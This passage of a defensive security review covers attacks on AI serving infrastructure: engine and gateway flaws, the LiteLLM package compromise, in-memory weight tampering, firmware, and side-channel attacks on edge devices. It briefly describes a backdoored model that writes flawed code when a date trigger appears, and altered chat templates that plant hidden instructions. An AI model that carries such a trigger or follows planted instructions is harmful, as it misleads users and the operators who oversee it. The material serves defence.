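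Meta and Modular switched to formats that carry only data, which removes the cause of the flaw. NVIDIA added a check that the sender knows a secret key, which works only as long as the key stays secret. vLLM changed its default to a newer engine that doesn't have the flaw. SGLang's fixes were incomplete, and the flaw kept reappearing. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described it in two optional SGLang modules in March 2026 and in a third in July.

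In October, the same mistake turned up in LMCache. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that, by default, other machines can't reach the standalone cache server. But the project's Kubernetes example makes the server listen on every network interface, and its official containers run as root.

A private network blocks these attacks but not those that arrive through the public API. For example, a vLLM flaw listed in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, let any API user send data that the engine deserialised unsafely.

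Attackers can also use media files. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes an attack on vLLM that combined two bugs. First, an invalid image produced an error message containing a memory address. Computers place programs at random addresses so that attackers have to guess them, and this leak cut the possibilities from four billion to about eight, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Second, a malicious video could overflow the decoder's memory and let the attacker take control of the server. A default vLLM server had no authentication, and adding an API key did not help because one route processed the input before checking the key. Servers without a video model were not vulnerable.

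Missing authentication alone can let an attacker steal model weights without running exploit code on the server. In July 2026, CERT/CC published six more SGLang flaws. If the operator had not set any API keys, an attacker could tell the server to broadcast its weights and then collect them.

| Cause | Example | What an attacker needs | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialisation on an exposed internal port | SGLang (CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060) | Access to the port, with the module turned on | 0.5.10 |
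| Unsafe deserialisation on an exposed internal port | LMCache (CVE-2026-105192) | Access to the port | None as of 7 October 2026 |
| Unsafe deserialisation in the public API | vLLM (PYSEC-2026-2018) | Access to the API | 0.11.1 |
| Input parsing | vLLM (CVE-2026-22778) | Access to a server with a video model | 0.14.1 |
| Input parsing | SGLang (CVE-2026-15974), where an image link can read local files and internal services | Access to the API | None as of 30 July 2026 |
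| Missing authentication | SGLang (CVE-2026-15978) | Access to a server with no API keys | None as of 30 July 2026 |

### Attacks on LiteLLM gateways

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that forwards an organisation's requests to many model providers. It needs a key for each provider, so a single break-in can expose every key. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) published an investigation of an attack on one such gateway.

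Microsoft concludes with high confidence that the attacker got in through the gateway, which was exposed to outside traffic. The evidence fits a combination of two known flaws. One let a logged-in user run commands through a feature for testing connections to outside tools. The other, in the web framework Starlette, could let a request skip the login. Brandefense, a security company, lists LiteLLM versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 as affected by the first flaw. CISA added that flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 June.

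The attacker's code first read the gateway's environment variables, which can include the provider keys, the gateway's master key, and the address and password of its database. The attacker used the database details to copy the tables that hold model settings and virtual keys, which the gateway issues to its own users. They also installed software to mine cryptocurrency, removed rival miners, and added a login key to keep access to the machine. Upgrading LiteLLM would not remove that login key or cancel the stolen credentials, so the operator also has to rebuild the machine and replace every key the gateway could read.

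Microsoft found that the earliest useful sign of the attack was the gateway starting a command shell, a download tool or a new Python program, which a gateway rarely needs to do. Other signs were programs running from temporary folders, reads of the environment variables, new login keys and connections to bare IP addresses. An administrator might do any of these legitimately, so an alert is stronger evidence of an attack when several occur together.

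Other cases suggest that attackers look for these gateways. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in June the security company Darktrace found cryptocurrency mining on a LiteLLM server that also had permission to use Amazon's hosted models. Attackers don't need an exploit to get into some gateways. Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the internet, and 294 of them accepted the example administrator key, "sk-1234", according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026).

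### Exposed monitoring

NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter reads each GPU's temperature, load, memory use and errors, and publishes them for monitoring systems such as Prometheus. NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in the exporter on 28 July 2026. In October, *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reported how many servers were exposed.

Researchers at the security company Lava scanned the internet four times between March and May. They found more than 2,000 servers that published this data without requiring a login, covering over 12,000 GPUs at nearly 300 organisations. About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging pages, some of which keep a request open for as long as the sender asks. Enough simultaneous requests can use up the exporter's memory and crash it. The researchers first blamed the operators, but then found the same pages in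 an unmodified copy of NVIDIA's official container.

Crashing the exporter cuts off the operator's view of the GPU's data. It does not by itself stop the model, though Lava says it may disrupt AI workloads. A tenant trying to flip bits in GPU memory could crash the exporter first, and nobody would see the rise in corrected errors. Monitoring systems should therefore raise an alarm when a GPU's data stops arriving.

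AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists exporter versions up to 4.8.2 as affected. Customers who rent GPUs should check their own machines, because they may have installed the exporter themselves. The cloud company Voltage Park confirmed that customers had set up all 71 exposed exporters found on its network. AMD's equivalent tool had a flaw that could let a stranger change a GPU's configuration, although AMD says the flaw affected only the Debian Linux package.

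### Why limits must count more than requests

A tenant can also exhaust a service with valid requests, because long prompts and answers use up GPU time and KV cache memory that other tenants need.

Suppose a GPU has 40 GB free for the KV cache, each token takes about 130 KB, and every tenant may send 60 requests per minute.

| | Tenant A | Tenant B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | 500 in, 200 out | 30,000 in, 2,000 out |
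| Requests per minute | 60 | 60 |
| Total tokens per minute | 42,000 | 1,920,000 |
| KV cache per finished request | 0.09 GB | 4.2 GB |
| Requests that fit in memory at once | More than 430 | 9 |

Both tenants stay within the request limit, but tenant B uses 46 times as many tokens as tenant A and can fill the cache with ten requests. A limit of 300,000 tokens per minute would allow 428 requests per minute from A and nine from B.

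Total tokens can also be a poor measure of how much GPU time a request uses. Suppose the GPU processes 10,000 prompt tokens per second and generates 50 answer tokens per second for each request. A request with 30,000 tokens in and 100 out takes about five seconds. One with 100 in and 30,000 out has the same total but takes about ten minutes, and it uses more memory as it runs. A quota should therefore weight answer tokens more heavily than prompt tokens or measure GPU time directly. It should also cap the length of each answer and the memory that a tenant can hold at once.

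The gateway can't predict how long an answer will be, but it can reserve quota for the maximum length when it accepts the request and release the unused part afterwards. Some legitimate requests will then wait for quota they don't end up using, so developers should set a realistic maximum.

Images and video can take a lot of memory and processing time before they become tokens. A blank image of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels may compress to about a megabyte, but decoding it at three bytes per pixel takes 1.2 GB. *SB2026010936* (Cybersecurity Help, 2026) describes a vLLM flaw that let crafted input exhaust resources during preprocessing. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes another that let unauthenticated users exhaust a server's memory through vLLM's support for the Nemotron-VL model. Operators should limit pixels, video frames and decoding time before full decoding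 starts.

Quotas can't prevent a single request from crashing the engine. The Hacker News notes that before version 0.30.0, a malformed cache salt could crash vLLM on servers that connected to LMCache's standalone cache. This is another reason not to accept salts from clients.

### What to harden first

The order below starts with the steps that limit who can reach a flaw, since these also help against flaws nobody has found yet.

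1. Put internal links on a private network. This includes ZeroMQ ports, cache servers, metrics and debugging pages. Authenticate the links as well where the software allows it, because any permitted machine can still attack through an open port. SGLang operators should also turn off its use of pickle between processes, which was still on by default in July. To test this step, scan every port from the internet and from a tenant's account. Only the gateway should answer.
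2. Require authentication on every route, and replace all example keys. Call each route without a key, including the administrative ones, and check that the server refuses before it processes any input.
3. Give each program only the rights it needs. The engine should run without root access, read the weights but not change them, and have no route to internal services through links in a prompt. Block outgoing connections except to listed addresses. Somebody has to maintain that list, but it would have hindered the LiteLLM attacker at several stages.
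4. Separate the credentials. Microsoft recommends a virtual key with a spending limit for each team, and a managed store for provider keys instead of environment variables. Revoke any exposed key immediately. LiteLLM removed a leaked file in May 2026 but left its key active, and an attacker later used it to distribute a malicious package, as Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports.
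5. Set quotas for each tenant at the gateway. To test them, send long prompts and long answers from one account while measuring the waiting time of another.
6. Set patch deadlines. Two days is reasonable for a flaw that lets strangers run code on a service they can reach, and two weeks for most others.

Operators who set a patching deadline also need a rule for flaws without a patch. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) reports that the maintainers did not respond before publication in May. When there is no patch, operators should turn off the affected feature, block access to it or take the server offline.

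Upgrading once is also not enough. SGLang 0.5.10 fixed the flaws from March, but OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) lists that version as the first with a different code injection flaw, which was still present in 0.5.22. Operators should check the versions they are running against new advisories every week, including for less prominent software such as NVIDIA's Triton inference server. In its May *Security Bulletin* (2026), NVIDIA tells Triton users to move to r26.03 or later.

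### Logs that do not keep prompts

Investigators need to know who sent a request, when, with which key and to which model. They also need the token counts, the response time, any error and the software version. They rarely need the prompt or the answer, and an intruder who reads a log containing prompts and answers gets months of conversations instead of one day's traffic.

The gateway should remove keys before it writes a log entry. If it replaces prompts with hashes, the hashes should use a secret key stored separately from the log. Otherwise, anyone with the log can hash likely prompts and look for a match. If engineers need full prompts to fix a fault, they should collect them from a test account or, with the customer's permission, from the customer's account for a few days under separate access controls.

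Crash files are easy to overlook, but they can contain prompts. SGLang, for example, includes a script that replays requests saved after a crash. CERT/CC found that the script loaded these files with pickle, so a tampered file could run code on an engineer's machine.

To test the logs, an operator can use a test key to send a request containing a unique phrase, then cause a harmless error. Neither the phrase nor the full key should appear in the gateway and engine logs, the monitoring system or the crash files.

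## Checking models, packages, firmware and chips before use

Hardening protects a service only if the software, model and hardware are the ones the supplier meant to ship. An attacker who alters one of them upstream gets past the operator's defences without attacking the operator directly.

A running model depends on at least eight inputs, often from different suppliers.

| Input | Usual source | What an altered copy could do |
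|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A model library such as Hugging Face | Change answers, or run code if the file format allows it |
| Tokenizer | The same folder as the weights | Change the words that the model reads or prints |
| Chat template and configuration | The same folder as the weights | Add hidden instructions or load extra code |
| Software packages | PyPI, the main public library of Python packages | Steal keys, prompts and weights |
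| Container image | A public registry | Anything an altered package could do |
| GPU driver | The GPU's manufacturer | Read or change every program's GPU memory |
| BMC, DPU and GPU firmware | Server and chip makers | Control the machine and survive a new operating system |
| Server and accelerator | A manufacturer or reseller | Underperform, or arrive with altered firmware |

### Model files that can run code

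PyTorch, the most common software for building models, traditionally saves weights with pickle, so a malicious model file can run code when it loads, as a pickled message can in a serving engine. PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025, made a restricted loader the default. Earlier versions offered it as an option, but a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) let a malicious file run code even with the option on.

Hugging Face's Safetensors format has no place for executable code. The file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each array of weights with its name, data type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. The loader only has to copy those numbers into memory.

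That protection covers only the weights. A model's folder can also contain Python files, and its configuration can list them as code for the loader to run. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs them only if the operator turns on `trust_remote_code`, which some models need to load. An operator who turns it on for an unfamiliar model loses most of the benefit of safetensors.

The chat template is also a small program, which combines the system's instructions and the conversation into the single text that the model receives. In 2024, llama-cpp-python, a package for running models on ordinary computers, had a flaw that let a malicious template run any code on the machine (CVE-2024-34359). Running templates in a sandbox prevents this, but a sandboxed template can still change the prompt. For example, an altered template could add an instruction to recommend a certain package whenever a user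 mentions Python. The weights would still match their published hash, and the user would never see the instruction.

A tokenizer translates between text and token numbers, so swapping two of its entries could make "deny" come out as "allow". Operators should therefore hash every file in the folder and compare the template and configuration with the last approved version. These two files are usually short enough for a person to read.

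Nobody can read a model's weights the way they can read source code. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Such a model would load safely from a safetensors file and pass any test that didn't mention 2024.

### The LiteLLM package compromise

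On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway software to PyPI. The attack began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their code. Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* quotes researchers who traced the campaign to 28 February, when a bot exploited a flaw in one of Trivy's workflows and stole an access token. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, did not remove all of the intruder's access. The attackers later used a compromise of Trivy to obtain a LiteLLM maintainer's PyPI credentials, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

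LiteLLM version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC with malicious code in the gateway's server file. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added a file that ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, warned a public security mailing list about this file. The malicious code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Trend Micro found that it could also spread through Kubernetes clusters and install a backdoor.

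A bug in the malware exposed it. According to Integrity360, a security company, the added file started a runaway chain of new processes that crashed a machine at FutureSearch, an AI company, and researchers there identified the cause at 11:48. Malware without this bug might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The attackers then tried to suppress the public report by flooding it with spam and, as Proulx (2026) found, using a hijacked account to close it. Operators should therefore follow independent security advisories as well as a project's own page.

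Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. Snyk estimates that LiteLLM has about 3.4 million downloads a day, which averages about 94,000 in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours. The number of infected machines was probably much lower, because many downloads are of older versions and one organisation may download the package many times. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded it through PyPI between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check, and operators should use that longer window.

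Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because the image pins each package to an exact version. Pinning would not have protected an operator who chose version 1.82.8 that morning and recorded its hash, but waiting a week before adopting new versions would have, because PyPI quarantined both malicious versions on the day they appeared. Comparing the packages with the public source code could also have exposed the attack, because the attackers bypassed the normal release process and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI.

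LiteLLM paused releases until 30 March while it rebuilt its release process. It compared earlier releases with their source code and began signing its container images. Operators should be as careful with their own scanners, which need access to code but not to the keys used to publish it. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* quotes a researcher who said the wider campaign involved five software distribution systems and targeted security tools because they tend to run near valuable credentials.

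### Tampering after the check

Attackers can alter a model after it passes every check. In August 2026, NVIDIA patched a flaw in NemoClaw, its software for AI agents. Researchers had used the flaw to reach Ollama, a program that runs models locally, and persistently alter a model's behaviour, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).

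An attacker can alter a model without altering the copy on disk. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration in which compromised infrastructure changed a model's answers. Eclypsium worked with NVIDIA on the demonstration, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026). In one case, the researchers remotely changed the weights to make the model estimate a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would not notice it.

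According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), the demonstration required the attacker to control the server's DPU or BMC, and some security settings had to be off. The attacker could then read and change the server's memory from the DPU. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such attacks and that strong memory-access protection blocks this route. The demonstration is good evidence that an attacker with this access can quietly alter a model, but it does not measure how often attackers get that far. The SemiAnalysis tests found a DPU link open on at least one server and BMC networks that tenants could reach, so the access is not purely hypothetical.

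Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a service that checks GPUs, servers and BMCs for tampering. NVIDIA has announced its own security platform. However, two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible.

Eclypsium's report describes an "integrity gap" between the model an operator verifies and the one that produces the answers (quoted in *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, International Business Times, 2026). An attacker doesn't need the DPU to exploit this gap. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes how a malicious Python module can rewrite weights in GPU memory using Rank-One Model Editing, a technique for changing individual facts a model has learned. The original file stays the same, so its hash still matches. A bad package like the one in the LiteLLM case could carry such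 a module. Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells a sensor that traces each GPU operation to the Python code that started it.

Operators can also hash the weights in GPU memory and compare the result with a hash recorded after a clean start. This would catch a malicious module that doesn't interfere with the check, but an attacker who controls the whole server could falsify the result. A separate machine can also send the model fixed questions and compare its answers with earlier ones. This can reveal broad damage but would miss a change on a subject the questions don't cover. Reloading the verified file removes the altered weights, although the attacker may still have access to the server.

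### Firmware and counterfeit chips

Reinstalling the operating system does not remove altered firmware. Eclypsium describes flaws in the baseboard management controller (BMC) of NVIDIA's DGX servers that would let a remote attacker install a permanent backdoor and control all the software on the machine, including its models. The company had already shown in 2019 that a malicious change to a rented server's BMC could remain after the server passed to another customer, an attack it called Cloudborne.

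Researchers keep finding BMC flaws. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that in August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen in products from manufacturers including HPE, Supermicro, Dell and Lenovo. The company's scans also found about 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet. In September, runZero's *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source BMC system, that let attackers bypass the login or gain extra rights.

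Manufacturers sign their firmware so that a server can reject altered copies. A valid signature shows that the manufacturer approved the file, but old versions with known flaws have valid signatures too. The server's check can also fail. In 2025, the security company Binarly described two flaws that made some Supermicro baseboard management controllers (BMCs) accept altered firmware (CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198). To exploit either flaw, an attacker first needed administrator access to the BMC.

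Operators should set a minimum firmware version for each component and block older ones where the hardware allows it. They should not rely only on the version reported by the baseboard management controller (BMC), because altered firmware can report any number. If the server has a separate security chip that measures firmware at start-up, the operator can compare its measurements with the manufacturer's published values. Otherwise, the safest course is to reinstall the firmware from a verified file before first use. If the BMC itself is suspect, the operator should do this with equipment that bypasses it.

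*AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) warns that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. Building a working copy of a modern GPU with a hidden backdoor would be extremely difficult, so a dishonest seller is more likely to relabel a cheaper card or sell a worn one as new, which mainly threatens reliability.

Attestation can expose a fake of a recent NVIDIA server GPU because the fake lacks the secret built into a genuine chip at the factory. For other cards, buyers can check the serial number with the manufacturer and compare the memory size and full-load speed with the official specifications. Buyers should also check how many damaged memory rows a card has replaced, since a worn but genuine card would still pass attestation.

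### The inference provider as a supplier

A company that sends prompts to an outside provider also depends on all of that provider's suppliers. It may act on the provider's responses, which an intruder could alter. Suppose a coding agent asks an outside model to repair a program that can't connect to a payment service. The correct answer changes two lines of code, but an intruder at the provider adds a third, which turns off the check that the payment service is genuine. If the agent has permission to publish code, customers' card details could be at risk within minutes.

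Eclypsium's report similarly warns that a small change to a running model could make it more likely to weaken certificate checks or choose an unsafe package (Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*). Somebody who controls the provider's gateway could also edit answers on their way to the customer without altering the model, and so could a company that resells access to other providers' models. TLS doesn't prevent this because the encryption ends at the gateway or the reseller's server.

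The customer can't hash weights that it never receives. Attestation can help if the provider offers it, but most of the protection has to come from limiting what an answer can do:

- The agent should install packages only from an internal store of approved versions.
- It should run code in a sandbox without access to production keys.
- A separate program with fixed rules should reject dangerous changes, such as turning off certificate checks.
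- A person should approve payments, deletions and changes to access rights.

For important decisions, the customer can put the same question to a second provider. Disagreement is a reason to investigate, though uncompromised models often disagree too. The two providers may also use the same cloud or the same open model, in which case a single compromise could affect both answers. The contract should require the provider to name its subcontractors, announce model changes and report breaches quickly. It should also let the customer obtain request records, because investigators may need to find every answer that an agent acted on during a breach.

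### An admission procedure

The operator should let production servers load only what has passed through an internal store, in these steps:

1. **List the parts.** Write a bill of materials, which is an inventory of every component and its version. It should cover the model files, any adapters (small files that modify a model), the packages that other packages install, the container image, the driver, the firmware and the hardware serial numbers. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats, can both describe AI models. If another package turns out to be malicious, the operator can search this list to find the affected servers.
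2. **Fix and hash each version.** Download an exact version instead of "latest", and record a hash of every file. At 2 GB per second, hashing the 140 GB of weights in a model with 70 billion parameters takes 70 seconds. Hold new packages for a week unless they fix an urgent flaw.
3. **Check signatures and provenance.** A provenance record links a file to its source code and the system that built it. Compare all three with what the operator expects, and get the supplier's public key from somewhere other than the page that hosts the file. An unsigned file isn't necessarily malicious, but somebody should compare it with the source or build it from the source.
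4. **Restrict the model files.** Accept safetensors and reject custom code that nobody has reviewed. If a model exists only as a pickle file, convert it on a disposable machine. Review every change to the template, tokenizer and configuration.
5. **Load everything in isolation.** Use a machine with no internet access and no real credentials. Record which programs start, which files they open and where they try to connect. Fake cloud keys are useful bait because an ordinary model has no reason to read them.
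6. **Test the model's behaviour.** Compare its answers with those of the previous version, especially on tasks where an agent will act on them. Include different dates, languages and customer names, since any of these could trigger a hidden behaviour.
7. **Release in stages.** Sign the approved set of files with the operator's own key, and set production servers to reject anything else. Send the new version 1% of traffic, then 10%, then the rest, and keep the previous version ready.
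8. **Check again.** Verify the files at each restart, and use the bill of materials for the weekly check against new advisories.

Staged release is better at catching ordinary faults than hidden triggers. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and one request in 100,000 contains the trigger. A stage that receives 1% of traffic handles 10,000 requests a day, so the chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is about 10%, and somebody would still have to notice the bad answer.

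| Check | What it proves | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one the operator recorded | That the recorded file was safe |
| Signature | Somebody with the signing key approved the file | That the signer was honest or the key was secure |
| Provenance record | Which source and build system the signer says produced the file | That the source was safe or the build system was secure |
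| Bill of materials | Which components the operator or supplier has listed | That the list is complete or the components are safe |
| Safetensors | The weights file contains no code for the loader to run | That the model behaves well or the other files are harmless |
| Isolated loading | What the software did during the test | What it will do later or on another machine |
| Behaviour tests | How the model answered the test questions | How it will respond to an unknown trigger |
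| Staged release | That monitoring found no fault in the traffic so far | That no rare or targeted fault exists |
| Firmware signature and version | The manufacturer approved a file that meets the minimum version | That the file has no unknown flaws or that the server is running it |
| GPU attestation | The GPU has a genuine identity and approved firmware | That the rest of the server is safe |

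## Protecting models and data on devices others can handle

An attacker who has bought or stolen an edge device can buy more copies to practise on and does not need to keep any of them working.

### Where weights, keys and inputs appear

Tesla's Autopilot computer is a well-studied example. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues analysed the fourth version, from 2023. The computer downloads encrypted model weights and a separately encrypted key for them. A safety processor decrypts the key, and the computer decrypts the weights only inside memory reserved for its AI accelerator. Tesla also encrypts the computer's storage.

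Most edge devices hold similar secrets in three places.

| Place | Weights | Keys | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | The model file, inside an app, the firmware or a download | Key files, or fuses inside the chip | Saved images, recordings and conversations |
| Memory | The whole model, usually decrypted | Any key that software is using | The current image or prompt |
| Computation | Each weight as the chip multiplies by it | Each key as the chip decrypts with it | Every number the model computes from the input |

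Encrypting the storage protects only the first row.

### Architecture, weights and behaviour

Suppose a factory camera uses a model to check metal parts for cracks. An attacker may want the model's architecture, which is the number, type and size of its layers. Many companies use a published architecture, so this is often the least valuable part. The weights are worth more because they are what the company paid to train, and an attacker who has both the weights and the architecture can copy the model exactly.

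An attacker can also copy the model's behaviour without recovering either. They show the camera thousands of parts, record its verdicts and train a new model to imitate them. Encryption and tamper detection don't prevent this, because the attacker is using the camera normally. The developer can make imitation harder by having the camera return only a verdict, without a confidence score.

### Copying files and reading memory

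The easiest attack is to copy an unprotected model, because anyone can download a phone app and unpack it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the research, describes a study in which researchers extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. An older survey, which *NeuroDeX* (2025) summarises, found that 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models. Researchers could extract the models from 66% of the rest, so about 80% of the apps were vulnerable.

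A thief may be able to use a model without understanding how it works. The tool DeMistify writes scripts that run a model through the original app's code, and it worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. Some developers compile the model into program code, which defeats many extraction tools, but NeuroDeX and similar tools can decompile it.

Encrypting the model file stops simple copying, but the device has to decrypt the model to use it. An attacker with full control of their own phone can then copy the weights from memory, which *TensorShield* (2025) describes as easy and cheap. Someone who can't break into the software can attach probes to the wiring between the processor and its memory, or use a cold-boot attack. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists an earlier cold-boot attack that recovered the structure and weights of a model on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a small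 USB accelerator. Memory encryption makes these attacks harder, though TEE.fail defeated it on servers.

### Inferring a model from power or electromagnetic signals

A chip's power use and the radio waves it gives off depend slightly on the numbers it is processing. To find one of a model's weights, an attacker feeds the device known inputs and records the power use or radio waves each time. The attacker predicts the signal that each possible value of the weight would cause, and the value whose predicted signal best matches the recordings is probably correct. The signal is faint, so this takes many recordings. The attacker also has to work through the layers in order, because each layer's inputs come from the one before.

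Early attacks on commercial edge chips recovered either the architecture or a small share of the weights. *TPUXtract* recovered the layer settings of models on Google's Edge TPU, including MobileNet V3 and ResNet-50, with 99.91% accuracy. It ran its own layers on the same board and compared the signals. This method would not work on a product that accepts only the manufacturer's models. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) extracted weights from NVIDIA's Jetson devices, which are small computers for robots and cameras. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), this took about 15 million recordings over ten days on a Jetson Nano, and the attacker had to know the architecture and choose the inputs.

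*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked the newer Jetson Orin Nano, including the specialised Tensor Cores that perform most of the computation in large models. By combining signals from many calculations that use the same weight, the attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives both 100,000 and 300,000 as the average number of recordings, but either is far below the millions that BarraCUDA needed.

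*Kraken* also detected leakage from an RTX 4090 graphics card running a small language model, through glass and from a metre away. This is not yet a practical attack. The researchers made two million recordings and assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights, yet the correct value of the eighth did not always rank first.

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, explain why stealing a whole model is much harder than stealing a few weights. They simulated an attacker with noise-free recordings. Extracting a simple eight-layer network took 5,000 recordings, and the 11-layer VGG-11 took 20,000. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers to extract, 200,000 recordings were not enough, and the computation cost more than $5,000.

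Weights are hard to recover partly because the data varies less in deeper layers, which leaves less to distinguish one possible weight from another, and partly because rounding can make different weights produce the same result. At a realistic noise level, an attack using 12.24 million recordings recovered only 34% of the weights in the first layer of EfficientNet-B0, a common image model, and less than 2% in the second. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has extracted every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device.

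This reassuring result doesn't cover every product, because the simulation used 16-bit floating-point numbers and many edge devices use integers to save memory and power. *Kraken* attacked a model with 8-bit integers, and Qaiss and colleagues acknowledge that integer models may be easier to extract.

An attacker may also need only part of the model. In the simulations, Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the rest. This took much less training data than starting from scratch and produced copies that were better for designing inputs that fool the original. *Kraken* points out that companies that adapt a public language model often change only a small set of weights, so an attacker could ignore the others.

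### Recovering what the user typed

The same signals can reveal the user's data. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues targeted the inputs to models on Google's Edge TPU, because such devices often process medical images or biometric data.

Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, placed a probe under a Raspberry Pi 5 running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. They made 120,750 recordings while the model generated 50 words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression". A classifier identified the word with 97.2% accuracy on recordings it had not been trained on. With only 250 training recordings per word, its accuracy was 89%.

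For words outside the training set, a second method ranked all 128,256 tokens the model can produce. The correct token was among the top 100 in 67% of cases, but never among the top five. The team also reconstructed prompts and found the sensitive word in 88.7% of them, but every prompt only asked the model to say "hello" and that word.

The researchers fixed the processor's speed and used an electrical signal from the board to align the recordings. An attacker couldn't count on being able to do either. The training and test data also came from the same set of recordings, so the result doesn't show that a classifier trained on one Raspberry Pi would work on another. The attack is most plausible against a device, such as a clinic's check-in terminal, that answers predictable questions and sits where somebody could hide a probe.

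### Causing faults

An attacker can make a device malfunction instead of measuring it. A brief drop in voltage can cause a chip to skip an instruction or get a comparison wrong. If this happens while the chip is checking a signature, it may accept software it should reject. Rowhammer also causes faults, but through software.

Kühnapfel and colleagues used a voltage drop to make Tesla's security processor accept their own certificate, and then ran their own code on the Autopilot computer. Of 60,083 attempts, 292 succeeded, or about one in 206. The equipment made 33 attempts a second, so an attempt succeeded every six seconds on average. The team measured this on a single chip, after removing several components from the board.

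The attack exposed the key that decrypts the weights, because the safety processor holds that key in memory that software can read. The chip's root key appears to be safe, because the hardware loads it directly into a key slot, a small storage area that the encryption engine can use but software can't read. An intruder may still be able to use such a key while controlling the device, but can't copy it elsewhere. Kühnapfel and colleagues therefore advise manufacturers to use key slots whenever possible.

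The team found no added protection against this attack in the newer version of the computer. An attack on an earlier Autopilot computer had already let researchers extract any code or user data they wanted, according to the conference programme of the CCC, a German hacker association. Press reports put the cost of the tools at about €600.

A fault attack on one device can also lead to an easier attack on others. *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* (Katze, 2025) describes using faults to copy the boot ROM, the permanent start-up code, from an NVIDIA Tegra X2 chip. The code contained a flaw that an attacker can exploit over USB. NVIDIA can't patch the boot ROM in chips it has already made, so the flaw affects every Tegra X2, including those in Magic Leap headsets and two older Autopilot computers.

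| Device | Access | Measurements or attempts | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Coral Edge TPU (Kurian and colleagues) | Fan and heat sink removed, own models loaded | Not comparable | Architecture and layer settings, with 99.91% accuracy |
| Jetson Nano (*BarraCUDA*) | Probe near the GPU, known architecture, chosen inputs | About 15 million | Some weights |
| Jetson Orin Nano (*Kraken*) | Probe near the GPU, chosen inputs | 100,000–300,000 on average | All 288 weights in the first of two layers |
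| Raspberry Pi 5 (Alhalawani and colleagues) | Probe under the board, fixed processor speed | 120,750 | Which of 50 words the model generated, with 97.2% accuracy |
| Tesla Autopilot, fourth version (Kühnapfel and colleagues) | Opened board, control of the voltage | 60,083 | Control of the computer and the key to the weights; 0.5% of attempts succeeded |

An attacker who wants a whole model will usually look for a copy of the model file, an encryption key or a flaw in the device's start-up process before trying to infer the weights from physical measurements of the device.

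### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it prevents | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Starting unapproved software | Faults, boot ROM flaws, mistakes in approved software | Key management and a slightly slower start |
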